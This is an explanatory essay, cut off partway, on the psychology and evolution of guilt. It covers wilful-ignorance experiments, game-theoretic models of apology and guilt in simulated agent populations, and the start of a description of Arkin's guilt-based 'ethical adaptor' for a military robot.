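The best evidence for guilt in the 20-country study may be how many people declined free information about how their choices would affect a stranger. Anyone who only wanted to be kind had every reason to look. The share of fair choices was 19 percentage points lower when people could remain ignorant, so it seems that many people would treat a stranger fairly if they knew the consequences but do not take the trouble to find out. Researchers call this wilful ignorance. A meta-analysis that Molho cites had already found that it makes people less generous, though only in Western samples.

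The usual explanation is that people want to choose what is better for themselves without feeling guilty. If Maya never finds out what the coffee growers earn, she can keep buying her favourite brand and feel less guilty. Regner's experiment fits this explanation, because guilt-proneness was related to giving in the ordinary version of his game but not when participants had an excuse for behaving selfishly.

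The simple theory of guilt aversion has trouble explaining wilful ignorance, because it implies that a player can do better by finding out whether her choice would harm someone. Suppose that the selfish option gives her one extra point, but there is an even chance that it will make the other player lose 4 points he was counting on. If her θ is 0.5, causing that loss would make her feel guilt equivalent to losing 2 points. If she looks first, she can take the extra point when this is harmless and give it up when it is not, so she gains half a point on average. If she takes the selfish option without looking, she gains one point but has an even chance of losing 2 to guilt, so on average she gains nothing.

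A player of this kind should therefore always look, because the formula counts the harm she does even if she never finds out about it. Real people who avoid looking must mind something else, probably how it feels to know they have hurt someone, and for some of them not looking is the easiest way to avoid that feeling. This is closer to the philosophy blogger's view that guilt makes people want to get rid of a feeling than to the view that it makes them want to do right by others.

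People may have other reasons for not looking, such as finding it too much trouble or assuming that the better option for themselves is harmless. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, report several motives besides wanting an excuse to be selfish. If they are right, part of the 19-point difference is unrelated to guilt.

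In *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, Caviola and Faulmüller (2014) offer a more cynical explanation, that people mostly pursue their own interests as long as they can still appear fair to others and to themselves. Their review emphasises that people become less generous when nobody relevant is watching. The 20-country study did not find this, at least with an audience of strangers. But wanting to appear fair to oneself fits wilful ignorance very well. It is also hard to separate from guilt, because a person who can no longer think of herself as fair will probably feel guilty. The two explanations differ mainly in whether she cares about the stranger at all.

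Molho and her colleagues conclude that it should be harder for people to ignore what their choices do to others, for example when they shop or invest. Their experiment supports this advice whichever explanation is right, since people chose more fairly when they saw the information. However, participants could not leave the game or put the information out of their minds before choosing, whereas a shopper who dislikes a label about coffee growers' wages can go to a shop without one.

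## Why would an emotion that costs its bearer evolve?

In the Tilburg coin game, writing about guilt cost self-interested students about €1.30 each. Guilt can lead to much greater losses outside the laboratory, where guilty people confess to things nobody would have discovered, accept punishment and pay compensation. Natural selection favours traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce, so one might expect people without guilt to have replaced those who feel it long ago. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) contrasts guilt with fear, which is also unpleasant but has the obvious advantage of keeping people away from predators such as tigers.

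Guilt may have evolved because it is good for groups, but biologists are wary of explaining a trait this way. A village whose members feel guilty about cheating would probably do better than a village of cheats, but a cheat in the honest village would do best of all, so cheating should spread there. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016) still treats group-benefit explanations as possible in principle. In *Guilt by association*, Deem and Ramsey (2016) also consider whether guilt evolved for the individual's benefit or the group's. They complain that evolutionary accounts give little attention to the large body of evidence that guilt harms the people who feel it. Most of these accounts try to explain guilt by some benefit to the individual that outweighs the harm.

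### Cheating, promises and second chances

Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, showed how natural selection can favour helping others who are likely to return the help. If Maya drives her friend to hospital and the friend later looks after Maya's children, both may be better off than if each had managed alone. But one of them might accept help and never return it. Trivers lists "aspects of guilt", along with friendship, gratitude and suspicion, among the adaptations that regulate this system. Guilt can stop people from cheating a partner whose help they will need again. If they cheat anyway, it can prompt them to make amends before the partner gives up on them.

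This fits the evidence that guilt is mostly about harm to others, particularly people one is close to. But it does not explain why people need guilt when prudence might be enough, since someone who worked out that her friend was worth more to her than the better offer would also keep her promise. A possible reply is that people are bad at weighing a distant loss against an immediate gain, and an unpleasant feeling now helps correct the mistake.

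The economist Robert Frank argued instead, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), that being prone to guilt can benefit people by leading others to trust them. Someone who keeps promises only when it benefits them is a poor partner for anything that is hard to supervise, such as looking after money. If others can tell that Maya would feel terrible about stealing from them, they will trust her with opportunities that they would not offer a more calculating person. She could therefore benefit from being prone to guilt even if she never does anything wrong. This works only if people can recognise a tendency to guilt and it is hard to fake.

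The philosopher Cailin O'Connor thinks the evidence does not quite fit this account. In *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), she points out that guilt has no characteristic face or posture, which is odd if it evolved as a signal. The failed search for a guilty face supports her objection, but Frank's argument does not strictly require such a face. People who have known Maya for years can judge from her past conduct whether she would feel guilty. This would work better in small groups whose members know each other well than among strangers.

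O'Connor's *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016) separates the benefits of guilt before bad behaviour from its benefits afterwards. Anticipatory guilt can save people from being punished or from losing other people's help. It can also keep them committed to a risky joint project. Game theorists study such projects with the "stag hunt", in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 points, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If his partner is reliable, a hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets 3 points instead of 4, so he would benefit from guilt that kept him from leaving.

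The benefits of feeling guilty after the act are harder to see. Once Maya has gained from taking the better offer, guilt can only lead her to give some of that gain back. Rosenstock and O'Connor built their model to find out when such guilt could benefit the person who feels it.

### A model of guilt and apology

The agents in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Every payoff is one point higher than in the version Pereira and his co-authors use, so the temptation to defect is the same. After each round, the pair has a fixed chance of playing again. If this chance is 95%, they play 20 rounds on average.

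Agents sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. Without such mistakes, there would be little for an apology to repair. A strategy called grim trigger, for example, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Two players using it cooperate until one of them defects by mistake, and both are worse off from then on. If each player has a 1% chance of a mistake in every round, the chance of this happening within 20 rounds is about one in three.

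The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Usual move | If the partner defects | If it defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | Cooperates | Carries on cooperating | Does not apologise |
| **Defector** | Defects | Carries on defecting | Does not apologise |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperates | Defects from then on | Does not apologise |
| **Guilt-prone** | Cooperates | Defects from then on, unless the partner apologises convincingly | Apologises |
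| **Faker** | Defects | Carries on defecting | Apologises |

Guilt-prone agents always apologise convincingly, while fakers succeed only some of the time. An agent loses points when it apologises, and in the basic version both types lose the same number. The partner does not receive these points, just as it does not receive the points lost to guilt (γ).

The sacrifice makes the apology a costly signal, because it is more worthwhile for a sincere person than for a faker. If Maya hopes to be friends with someone for years, being forgiven is worth a considerable sacrifice. It is worth less if she intends to let the friend down again next week, because she will soon have to make the same sacrifice again.

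To see whether guilt can last, Rosenstock and O'Connor look for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, the few who use a different one do worse and die out. Guilt-prone agents are stable against fakers only if they earn more from each other than a faker earns from them.

Take a case with a 95% chance of another round, a 1% chance of a mistake, a 95% chance that a fake apology works, and an apology that costs 0.1 points. The model's formulas then give the following:

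1. Two guilt-prone agents each earn slightly less than 2 points a round, because of mistakes and the occasional apology. Over 20 rounds, that makes 39.8 points.
2. A faker with a guilt-prone partner earns about 2.87 points a round while the partner still trusts it, and 0.91 afterwards. Both figures include the cost of apologising.
3. Because each fake apology has a small chance of failing, the partner's trust lasts for about 10.3 of the 20 rounds on average.
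4. The faker therefore earns (10.3 × 2.87) + (9.7 × 0.91), or about 38.4 points.

When apologizing deducts points, fakers earn less than guilt-prone agents and cannot spread. If apologies deducted no points, a faker would earn 40.4 points to a guilt-prone agent's 39.8, and fakers could invade. Fakers lose more points to apologies because they defect in 99 rounds out of 100, while guilt-prone agents defect in one. Over 20 rounds, a faker loses about 2 points this way and a guilt-prone agent loses 0.02.

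The other strategies also fail to invade. Against guilt-prone partners, a grim trigger earns about 35 points, a cooperator 33.5 and a defector 22.2. The cooperator does badly because it never apologises for its mistakes, so its partner eventually stops cooperating with it.

The next table shows how much payoff an agent must lose by apologizing if guilt-prone agents are to resist fakers, again with a 1% chance of a mistake.

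| Chance that a fake apology works | Cost needed, 20 rounds on average | Cost needed, 10 rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | None | 0.06 |
| **95%** | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| **99%** | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| **100%** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Longer relationships help, because fakers have more time to be found out and guilt-prone agents have more to gain from forgiveness. If fake apologies always worked, guilt-prone agents could resist fakers only if apologizing took more than a point from the apologizer, which is what an agent gains by defecting on a cooperator. The same threshold applies to γ in a single round. But if just one fake apology in ten fails, guilt-prone agents who play 20 rounds can resist fakers even when apologizing takes no points. In this model, guilt can therefore survive even if people aren't very good at spotting fake remorse.

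The fakers in the model, however, keep making costly apologies after their partner has stopped believing them. A faker that stopped at that point would be harder to keep out. In the 20-round case with a 95% success rate, the necessary cost would roughly double, from 0.03 to 0.06 points. That is still small, but the exact thresholds depend on which cheats the modellers include.

### Can guilt get started?

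A strategy that lasts once everyone uses it may still have trouble spreading. Defection is also evolutionarily stable in this model. In the example above, defectors earn 20.2 points from each other, while a lone guilt-prone agent among them earns only 17.3. About two-thirds of the difference comes from apologising, because the formulas deduct points from guilt-prone agents for an apology even when they defect in retaliation. In the simulations by Pereira, Han and colleagues, agents with social guilt avoid this loss by feeling no guilt towards defectors who show none.

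Rosenstock and O'Connor therefore also tested how easily guilt spreads from different starting points. They created 10,000 populations with random proportions of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers. In each population, strategies that earned more became more common, until nearly everyone was either guilt-prone or a defector. The share of populations that ended up guilt-prone indicates how likely guilt is to evolve if we know nothing about where a real population started.

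When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt was most likely to take over if agents lost 0.4 points for each apology. When they worked 90% of the time, the best loss for guilt was 0.2 points. At the lower success rates tested, any increase in the loss made guilt less likely to spread. Losing points deters fakers, but guilt-prone agents lose them too, so the loss helps guilt spread only if fakers are fairly convincing.

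Apologies helped guilt evolve more when people faking remorse had to sacrifice more than people who felt it. This could happen if people can read emotions somewhat and demand more from anyone whose remorse looks doubtful. A small sacrifice would then be enough from those who really were sorry.

People seem to be poor at spotting fake remorse, so costs probably matter for them. That would explain why costly apologies seem more sincere, but the model matches this finding only roughly. Nobody knows how often fake apologies succeed in real life, or how many points in the model would correspond to a real cost such as cancelling a meeting.

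The model also assumes that the agents who apologise are the same ones who forgive. An apology achieves nothing with someone who never forgives, and Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this to a secret handshake, which works only among people who know it. They acknowledge that their model does not explain how apologising and forgiving came to go together.

Players can also recover from mistakes without apologies. They can, for instance, retaliate only after two defections or overlook an occasional defection. Rosenstock and O'Connor reply that they do not need to show that guilt was the only solution. Giraffes evolved long necks to reach trees, but long necks may not have been the only way for them to get food.

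### Empathy and the people who forgive

In 2022, Ramsey and Deem argued that the accounts by Frank and the philosophers Richard Joyce and Scott James were each useful but did not solve the puzzle. Those accounts explained how anticipatory guilt helps people by preventing wrongdoing, but not how feeling guilty helps them once the wrong is done. Ramsey and Deem's own explanation emphasises empathy and what happens after the wrong, including how the community responds.

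Empathy would make Maya feel some of her friend's distress about the missed appointment, and she would want to relieve it. Her friends might see that she was suffering and take her back. If they had no sympathy for people who are sorry, her guilt would only add to her losses.

The complaint about earlier accounts does not apply very well to O'Connor, who discusses the benefits of guilt after wrongdoing at length. Her model with Rosenstock and the empathy account seem to answer different parts of the question. The model shows when apologising is beneficial, but assumes a population in which some agents already apologise and forgive. Empathy might explain how apology and forgiveness became linked, since it could lead wrongdoers to care about their victims and victims to forgive a wrongdoer who is suffering. The empathy account still needs something like the benefits in the model. A person whom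 the community takes back can cooperate with its members again, and this may have outweighed the disadvantages of her guilt.

Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt*, objects that Ramsey and Deem do not distinguish guilt clearly enough from shame, so it is uncertain which emotion they have explained. Kurth also thinks that empathy may explain more about the origins of shame than of guilt, and that guilt is probably not an adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because it benefited its bearers.

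The first objection also applies to the apology model. Its "guilt-prone" agents have no feelings, and they would behave the same way if they were ashamed or had merely learned good manners. Still, people in several cultures associate the wish to repair harm mainly with guilt, so an explanation of why people apologise and make amends is more likely to be about guilt, even if it does not exclude shame.

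Kurth's doubt that guilt is an adaptation is harder to answer. Guilt could be a by-product of other abilities, such as caring about others, learning rules and judging one's own behaviour. Rosenstock and O'Connor say we know guilt evolved, so researchers only need to explain which conditions favoured it. But if guilt is a by-product, its usefulness in apologies may have played no part in its origin, even if it helped to preserve guilt later.

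### Genes, culture and what a model can show

"Evolve" can refer to two processes. In genetic evolution, people who inherit a tendency to feel guilty leave more descendants, and the tendency spreads over many generations. In cultural evolution, people pick up habits and rules from parents, teachers or successful neighbours, and a way of handling wrongdoing can spread much faster. The same model can represent either process, because its points can stand for surviving children or for whatever makes other people worth copying.

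O'Connor thinks human morality comes from both of these processes and from what each person learns over a lifetime. Guilt clearly depends on culture, but she thinks it also has a biological basis, because sociopaths can reason and learn perfectly well but seem to lack the normal capacity for guilt. This is reasonable evidence that guilt depends on more than reasoning and teaching, but it does not show that natural selection favoured guilt in particular, since sociopaths also have other emotional deficits.

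Genes and culture may also have affected each other. If a community began to punish people who broke its rules, those who felt guilty at the thought of breaking them would have had an advantage. Once many people felt guilty easily, the community could have adopted rules that relied on conscience. A habit that people at first had to learn can also become more innate over generations, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. O'Connor acknowledges that the apology model includes none of this and calls its explanation of guilt partial.

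The model is about behaviour, because feelings affect survival only through what people do. O'Connor connects it to guilt through psychological evidence that guilt makes people apologise and accept losses. If apologising is an advantage under certain conditions, guilt should be too. But the same is true of any other trait that led people to apologise in the same way, so the model gives no reason to expect guilt rather than one of those traits.

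Rosenstock and O'Connor find that guilt can benefit the person who feels it if relationships last a long time, guilt is hard to fake, and apologizing takes little or moderate sacrifice. They do not claim that guilt arose in this way. Showing that would require evidence that our ancestors lived under such conditions and that a tendency to guilt spread because of them. Early humans probably dealt with the same people over long periods. It would be much harder to find out how often their fake apologies worked, since neither the apologies nor the feelings behind them left any remains.

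The missing history matters less to someone building artificial agents. A programmer can choose how long agents interact, how much they give up to apologize and how easily they can fake an apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor suggest that models like theirs could show how to keep guilt and cooperation stable in such a system, even if human guilt began differently.

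## What happens when guilt is put into simulated populations?

Rosenstock and O'Connor modelled apologising and forgiving, while Pereira and colleagues wanted a model in which agents could differ in guilt itself. Each of their agents counts its own wrongs and punishes itself when the count gets too high. The researchers then calculated whether these agents would spread through a population or die out.

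These simulations use evolutionary game theory. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces the method to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to study contests between animals. As in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, strategies that earn more points become more common, and the agents have no feelings. When an agent "feels guilty", the program just takes points away from it.

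### A count, a threshold and a penalty

An agent's guilt level, g, starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time the agent does something it considers wrong, which in this model means defecting. Every agent also has a fixed threshold, G. Once g reaches G, the agent gives up γ points and g goes down by 1. An agent with an infinite threshold never feels guilty, while an agent with a threshold of 0 feels guilty as soon as it defects. The main version of the model uses only these two extremes, which gives four types that behave differently:

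| Type | First round | Later rounds | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Never |
| **Defector** | Defects | Defects | Never |
| **Repeat offender** | Defects | Defects | After every defection |
| **Reformer** | Defects | Cooperates | After its one defection |

(The paper labels them C, D, DGD and DGC. It also has a cooperator that is capable of guilt, but this agent never defects, so it plays exactly like the ordinary one.)

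If Maya were a repeat offender, she would promise her friend a lift every week, then cancel and feel terrible each time. If she were a reformer, she would feel terrible after cancelling once and turn up from then on.

In the main calculations, each of 100 agents plays ten rounds with the others, and its score is its average payoff per round. An agent then compares its score with somebody else's and may copy that agent's strategy:

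probability of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (other's score − own score)))

Here β is how strongly agents respond to a difference in scores, and the researchers set it at 1. An agent copies another half the time if their scores are equal, 73% of the time if the other scores one point higher, and 27% of the time if the other scores one point lower. Better strategies therefore tend to spread, but worse ones sometimes spread by luck.

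Agents switch to a random strategy so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the whole population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population therefore nearly always uses a single strategy, and the researchers can calculate the share of time it spends using each one. If strategies made no difference to scores, a new strategy that started with one agent would take over 1 time in 100.

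To compare two strategies, Pereira and his co-authors ask which is risk-dominant. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if a lone A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than a lone B is to take over a population of As. In a large population, this is true when:

(A's payoff against A) + (A's payoff against B) > (B's payoff against A) + (B's payoff against B)

In other words, A earns more than B when half of their opponents play A and the other half play B.

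### Guilt towards everybody

In the first of the two 2017 models, agents have non-social guilt, which they feel after every defection, whatever the partner does. Suppose γ is 1.1 and a reformer meets a defector:

1. In the first round both defect, so neither earns anything. The reformer feels guilty and loses 1.1 points.
2. In the other nine rounds, the reformer cooperates and the defector doesn't. The reformer loses 1 point each time and the defector gains 2.
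3. The reformer ends up with −10.1 points, or −1.01 a round. The defector ends up with 18, or 1.8 a round.

Two reformers do much better together. Each loses 1.1 points to guilt in the first round, then earns 1 point in each of the remaining nine, for an average of 0.79 a round. But defectors are still risk-dominant, because their payoffs against the two types add up to 1.8 (1.8 + 0), while the reformers' add up to −0.22 (0.79 − 1.01).

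No value of γ would help, because guilt only takes points away from the reformer. Even if γ were 0, the reformer would cooperate for nine rounds with someone who never cooperated in return. Pereira and his co-authors tried values of 0.5, 1.1 and 10, and in each case the population spent nearly all its time as defectors.

### Guilt that depends on the partner

The second model has social guilt. An agent still feels guilty after defecting, unless its partner also defected and shows no guilt about it.

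A reformer that meets a defector now sees no sign of guilt, so it feels none. Both defect for all ten rounds and get 0. Two reformers see each other's guilt after the first round and cooperate from then on, so they still get 0.79 each. The reformer's payoffs now add up to 0.79 and the defector's to 0, which makes reformers risk-dominant.

With γ at 1.1, the population spends 67% of its time as reformers and 30% as defectors. A lone reformer among defectors earns no more than they do, so its spread depends on luck at first. Once there are two reformers, they earn 0.79 a round from each other while everyone else earns nothing. A lone reformer takes over the population about 7% of the time, seven times as often as it would by chance.

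The researchers also argue that social guilt is common sense, because it makes sense to feel guilty about harming someone only if that person isn't trying to harm you too. They give war as an example. Real guilt is probably less selective, since a soldier may well feel guilty about killing somebody who was trying to kill him. But defectors would exploit an agent that felt this sort of guilt, as they do in the first model.

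### How much guilt is enough?

Social guilt protects reformers only if γ is neither too small nor too large. The limits are easiest to see if we treat cooperation as giving up c points so that the other player gains b. In this game c is 1 and b is 2, so two cooperators each get b − c, or 1 point. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gets b.

The lower limit on γ comes from comparing repeat offenders with reformers. Both show guilt after the first round, so a partner with social guilt treats them alike. Their payoffs differ only in the later rounds, when the reformer loses c by cooperating and the repeat offender loses γ to guilt by defecting again. The reformer therefore does better only if γ is greater than c.

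The upper limit comes from defectors. A defector earns nothing from other defectors or from reformers. Two reformers each lose γ in the first round and then earn b − c in every later round. If Ω is the number of rounds, they come out ahead of defectors as long as γ is less than (Ω − 1)(b − c). Together the two limits give:

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, γ has to be between 1 and 9. With a hundred rounds, it could be as high as 99, because reformers would have far more time to recover their early losses.

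The next table shows what happens inside and outside these limits. The middle columns give the payoff per round when the partner is a reformer.

| γ | Reformer | Repeat offender | Defector | How the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0 | Defectors 72%, reformers 15%, repeat offenders 14% |
| **1.1** | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0 | Reformers 67%, defectors 30% |
| **10** | −0.10 | −8.20 | 0 | Defectors nearly all the time |

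When γ is 10, reformers never recover their first loss, so they would be better off defecting for ten rounds and earning nothing.

When guilt takes away 0.5 points a round, the failure is less direct. Repeat offenders earn more from reformers than reformers earn from each other, so repeat offenders replace reformers. But once only repeat offenders are left, each of them loses half a point a round to guilt and gets nothing in return. A defector in the same position loses nothing, so defectors then replace the repeat offenders. Guilt this weak therefore disappears from the population, even though defectors could not have replaced the reformers directly.

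### Why reformers are seldom on top

Pereira and his co-authors found that reformers were the most common type only when γ was between roughly 1.0 and 1.5 with b twice c, or between about 1.0 and 5.0 with b four times c. A γ between 1 and 9 guarantees only that reformers beat defectors and repeat offenders one at a time, and the population also contains cooperators.

A cooperator and a reformer behave identically after the first round. In the first round, the cooperator loses c by cooperating, while the reformer avoids that loss by defecting but loses γ to guilt. If γ is greater than c, the cooperator earns more. Cooperators can therefore enter the population whenever γ is high enough to keep repeat offenders out.

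When cooperators replace reformers, each member of the population earns 1 point a round instead of 0.79. But cooperators have no defence against defectors, who take over from them 63 times in 100. Defectors then dominate until reformers appear again.

How often a lone cooperator takes over a population of reformers depends on γ. When γ is 1.1, a cooperator earns only 0.01 points a round more than a reformer and takes over about 1.6 times in 100, not much more than chance. When γ is 1.5, the advantage is 0.05 points, and by the same calculation the cooperator takes over nearly 5 times in 100, which is close to the rate at which reformers replace defectors. If γ is much higher, cooperators replace reformers more often than reformers replace defectors.

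Han summarizes this work as showing that cooperation thrives when agents alleviate their guilt with partners who do the same. This is true for suitable values of γ, but the summary omits that their range may be narrow.

The researchers also tried agents that are slower to feel guilty. With a threshold of 3, a reformer defects in the first four rounds, feels guilty once and cooperates for the remaining six. The upper limit on γ, (Ω − G − 1)(b − c), falls from 9 to 6 because fewer rounds of cooperation remain to make up for the loss.

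Slower guilt benefits the agent, though. A reformer with a threshold of 3 exploits cooperators four times before it loses γ to guilt, so cooperators do better only if γ is above 4. This helps explain why reformers remained common over a wide range of thresholds. But two reformers with a threshold of 3 cooperate in only six rounds out of ten, compared with nine when the threshold is 0. Pereira and his co-authors found the most cooperation at the lowest threshold that kept reformers near their peak frequency. At very high thresholds, defectors took over again.

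### When noticing guilt takes effort

In the 2017 model, agents can see at no cost whether a partner feels guilty. People can't, and the failure to find a distinct facial expression of guilt suggests that they have to attend to what others say and do. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, therefore added a social cost, γs, which agents with social guilt incur for showing their own guilt and checking for their partner's. Agents with non-social guilt incur only γ, since they don't need to know anything about anyone else.

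The 2017 paper tested the two kinds of guilt separately. The 2025 model puts both in the same population, which makes six strategies: cooperators, defectors, and social and non-social versions of both reformers and repeat offenders.

A social reformer pays γs in every round in which it defects. With another reformer this happens only once, but with a defector it happens every time, because the reformer keeps checking for guilt that never appears. Social reformers are risk-dominant over defectors if:

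γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

For ten rounds with b = 2 and c = 1, this means γ + 11γs must be less than 9. If γ is 1.1, γs must stay below about 0.72. The limit on γs, for checking on others, is therefore much tighter than the limit on γ, for guilt itself, which could rise almost to 9 if γs were zero.

Even a small social cost creates a new problem, because reformers who don't check save the expense. With γ at 1.1 and γs at 0.1, the population can go round in a cycle:

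1. **Social reformers give way to non-social reformers.** Two social reformers earn 0.78 each. A non-social reformer among them earns 0.79, because it behaves in the same way without checking.
2. **Non-social reformers give way to defectors.** A defector earns 1.8 from each of them, while they earn 0.79 from one another.
3. **Defectors give way to social reformers.** A lone social reformer loses 0.1 a round by checking on defectors, so it needs some luck to get started. But when social reformers meet, they earn 0.78 each, and once there are enough of them they spread.

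Something similar can happen in an office. If every applicant has been honest for years, the manager may stop checking references, and nothing goes wrong until a dishonest person applies.

Cimpeanu and colleagues first tested the six strategies in a well-mixed population of 100, in which every agent plays every other. Social guilt did well if checking reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, and it was most common when γ was about equal to c. Non-social guilt never became established. It could always displace social guilt when checking reduced payoffs, but defectors then easily displaced it.

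### Neighbours and hubs

People deal more often with friends, colleagues and neighbours than with others, and they are likely to learn from the same people. Cimpeanu and his co-authors therefore also simulated two kinds of network in which agents play with and copy only those they are connected to.

The first was a 30-by-30 square lattice whose edges joined up, so each of the 900 agents had four neighbours. The second was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents. The researchers built it by adding agents one at a time, with each newcomer more likely to connect to agents who already had many connections. As a result, most agents had few connections, while a few hubs had a great many. The average was four, as on the lattice.

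Each agent started with one of the six strategies, chosen at random. Each simulation ran for a million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over the last 100,000. They repeated this 30 times for each setting on the lattice and 200 times on the scale-free networks.

The lattice made social guilt far more robust. With b at 2 and γs at 0 or 0.1, social reformers were the dominant type when γ was between about 1 and 8. This is almost the whole range in which they can beat defectors one to one, and much wider than the range from 1.0 to 1.5 in the 2017 model. This is probably because cooperators are safer on a lattice. If a few reformers turn into cooperators, defectors can no longer sweep through the whole population, because they can reach only their neighbours.

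The same thing can protect non-social reformers. Imagine a straight border on the lattice, with non-social reformers on one side and defectors on the other. Let γ be 1.1 and b be 4. Two reformers earn 2.59 a round from each other. A reformer loses 1.01 to a defector, and the defector earns 3.6. In a network, an agent's score is the total from all its neighbours, so at the border:

- a reformer has three reformers and one defector next to it, and scores (3 × 2.59) − 1.01 = 6.76;
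- a defector has one reformer and three defectors next to it, and scores 3.6 + 0 = 3.6.

The defector is therefore much more likely to copy the reformer than the other way round, and the border moves in the reformers' favour. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, a lone defector would meet only reformers and earn 3.6 to their 2.59. On the lattice, defectors have fewer people left to exploit when their neighbours copy them.

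Clustering does not always allow non-social guilt to survive. If b is only 2, the reformer at the border scores 1.36 and the defector 1.8, so the defectors advance. This crude example omits the other four strategies and assumes a straight border, but it fits the simulations fairly well. Non-social guilt did best when b was 4. On the lattice, it survived in modest numbers when checking noticeably reduced payoffs and γ was neither very low nor very high.

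On the scale-free networks with b at 4, non-social guilt became fairly common across all the values of γ and γs tested. Cooperation was also higher than on the lattice over a wide range of these values. With b at 2, the two kinds of network gave similar results. Earlier work had found that cooperators form clusters around hubs, and Cimpeanu and his co-authors think this also protects agents with non-social guilt. A hub with many cooperative partners collects points from all of them, so its partners tend to copy it.

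This advantage depends on adding up an agent's points instead of averaging them. If agents compared average points per partner, a hub with fifty cooperative partners would look no more successful than an agent with four. Adding may be right for a shop, which earns more with more customers, but it seems less suitable for friendships, because someone with fifty friends isn't necessarily better off than someone with four.

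The network results warrant caution for two other reasons. The charts of agents clustering show typical runs that the researchers chose because several strategies survived in them, though the paper's supplement contains more runs. Networks can also produce cooperation without guilt. On the lattice with b at 4, ordinary cooperators were the dominant type over a wide range of γ and γs, and social reformers overtook them only when γ was high. Guilt seems to matter most on the lattice when cooperation brings a smaller benefit, because cooperators then find it harder to survive on their own.

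### What the agents cannot do

The agents in both papers never make mistakes. An agent that means to cooperate always does, so only agents that set out to defect feel guilty. This is strange in a model of guilt, because well-meaning people often feel guilty about lapses. Maya, for example, might feel guilty because she forgot about the appointment. A cooperator in these simulations has nothing to feel guilty about, but if it sometimes defected by accident, being capable of guilt could change how it behaves.

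Mistakes could help guilt, because they would give it more to repair, as in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model of apology. They could also harm it by leading an agent with social guilt to overlook a partner's guilt or to see guilt that isn't there. Cimpeanu and his co-authors do not yet consider mistakes, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be stronger.

The agents cannot fake guilt either. Repeat offenders come closest, but they lose γ points whenever they show guilt. An agent that could show guilt without losing anything would be a repeat offender with a γ of 0. Social reformers can hold out against repeat offenders only if γ is above c, so they could not hold out against agents that fake guilt. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, by contrast, guilt can survive even when fakers succeed most of the time, because their victims eventually stop believing them.

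The simulations also don't include agents that cooperate conditionally without guilt. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did last. Two players using it earn 1 point a round, compared with 0.79 for two reformers. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player loses only 1 point over the whole game. Social guilt also works by treating partners differently according to how they behave, so agents may not need guilt to do this. The simulations show that social guilt can beat unconditional defection and, in some conditions, outlast unconditional cooperation, but not that it would beat tit-for-tat.

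The models also leave open how guilt originates. The 2017 calculations test whether a single reformer can spread among defectors, but the reformer already has everything it needs, including the ability to recognise guilt in others. In the network simulations, about two-thirds of the agents have guilt from the beginning, because four of the six strategies involve it. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* notes that the simulations show only whether guilt can survive and spread once it exists. In the same article, Rosenstock, who was not involved in the study, says that it makes too many assumptions to support strong conclusions but is useful for exploring where guilt can and can't last.

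Finally, defecting is the only wrong an agent can do in the models. This is narrower than the researchers' own idea of guilt. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021), Pereira, Han and Lopes give breaking a commitment to cooperate as an example of a wrong, but agents in the guilt simulations make no commitments.

Defecting is sometimes the right thing to do, as when two companies have secretly agreed to keep their prices high. If one of them lowers its prices, it has defected on its partner, and an agent built like those in the simulations would feel guilty about it. If both keep to the agreement, neither would feel guilty, although their customers pay too much. The customers are not players in the game, so harming them does not add to anyone's count of wrongs.

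## How can guilt be built into a single agent?

In the simulated populations, an agent's guilt was a count of its defections, and the researchers wanted to know whether agents that kept such a count would spread. An engineer who wants to give a single robot or program something like guilt must also decide how the agent detects that it has done wrong, what quantity represents its guilt, and what that quantity changes. Existing designs differ in all three. Maya, for instance, might realise what she has done when her friend rings from the hospital, feel worse the longer the friend has had to wait, and keep her next promise because she felt guilty.

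### A robot that loses its weapons

In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) used guilt to change how a military robot behaves after something has gone wrong. Their robot also has an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks those that would break them. The adaptor deals with harm that happens anyway. The US Army Research Office funded the project, but according to Communications of the ACM, it was unclear whether the Department of Defense would ever use the system.

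Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the adaptor in detail. It works like this:

1. Before firing, the robot estimates how many civilians and friendly soldiers the attack will kill or injure and how much civilian property it will damage.
2. Afterwards, it uses its sensors and reports from people on the ground to estimate the actual harm.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the first estimate by more than a set margin, the robot's guilt value rises. Criticism from its operators can also raise it.
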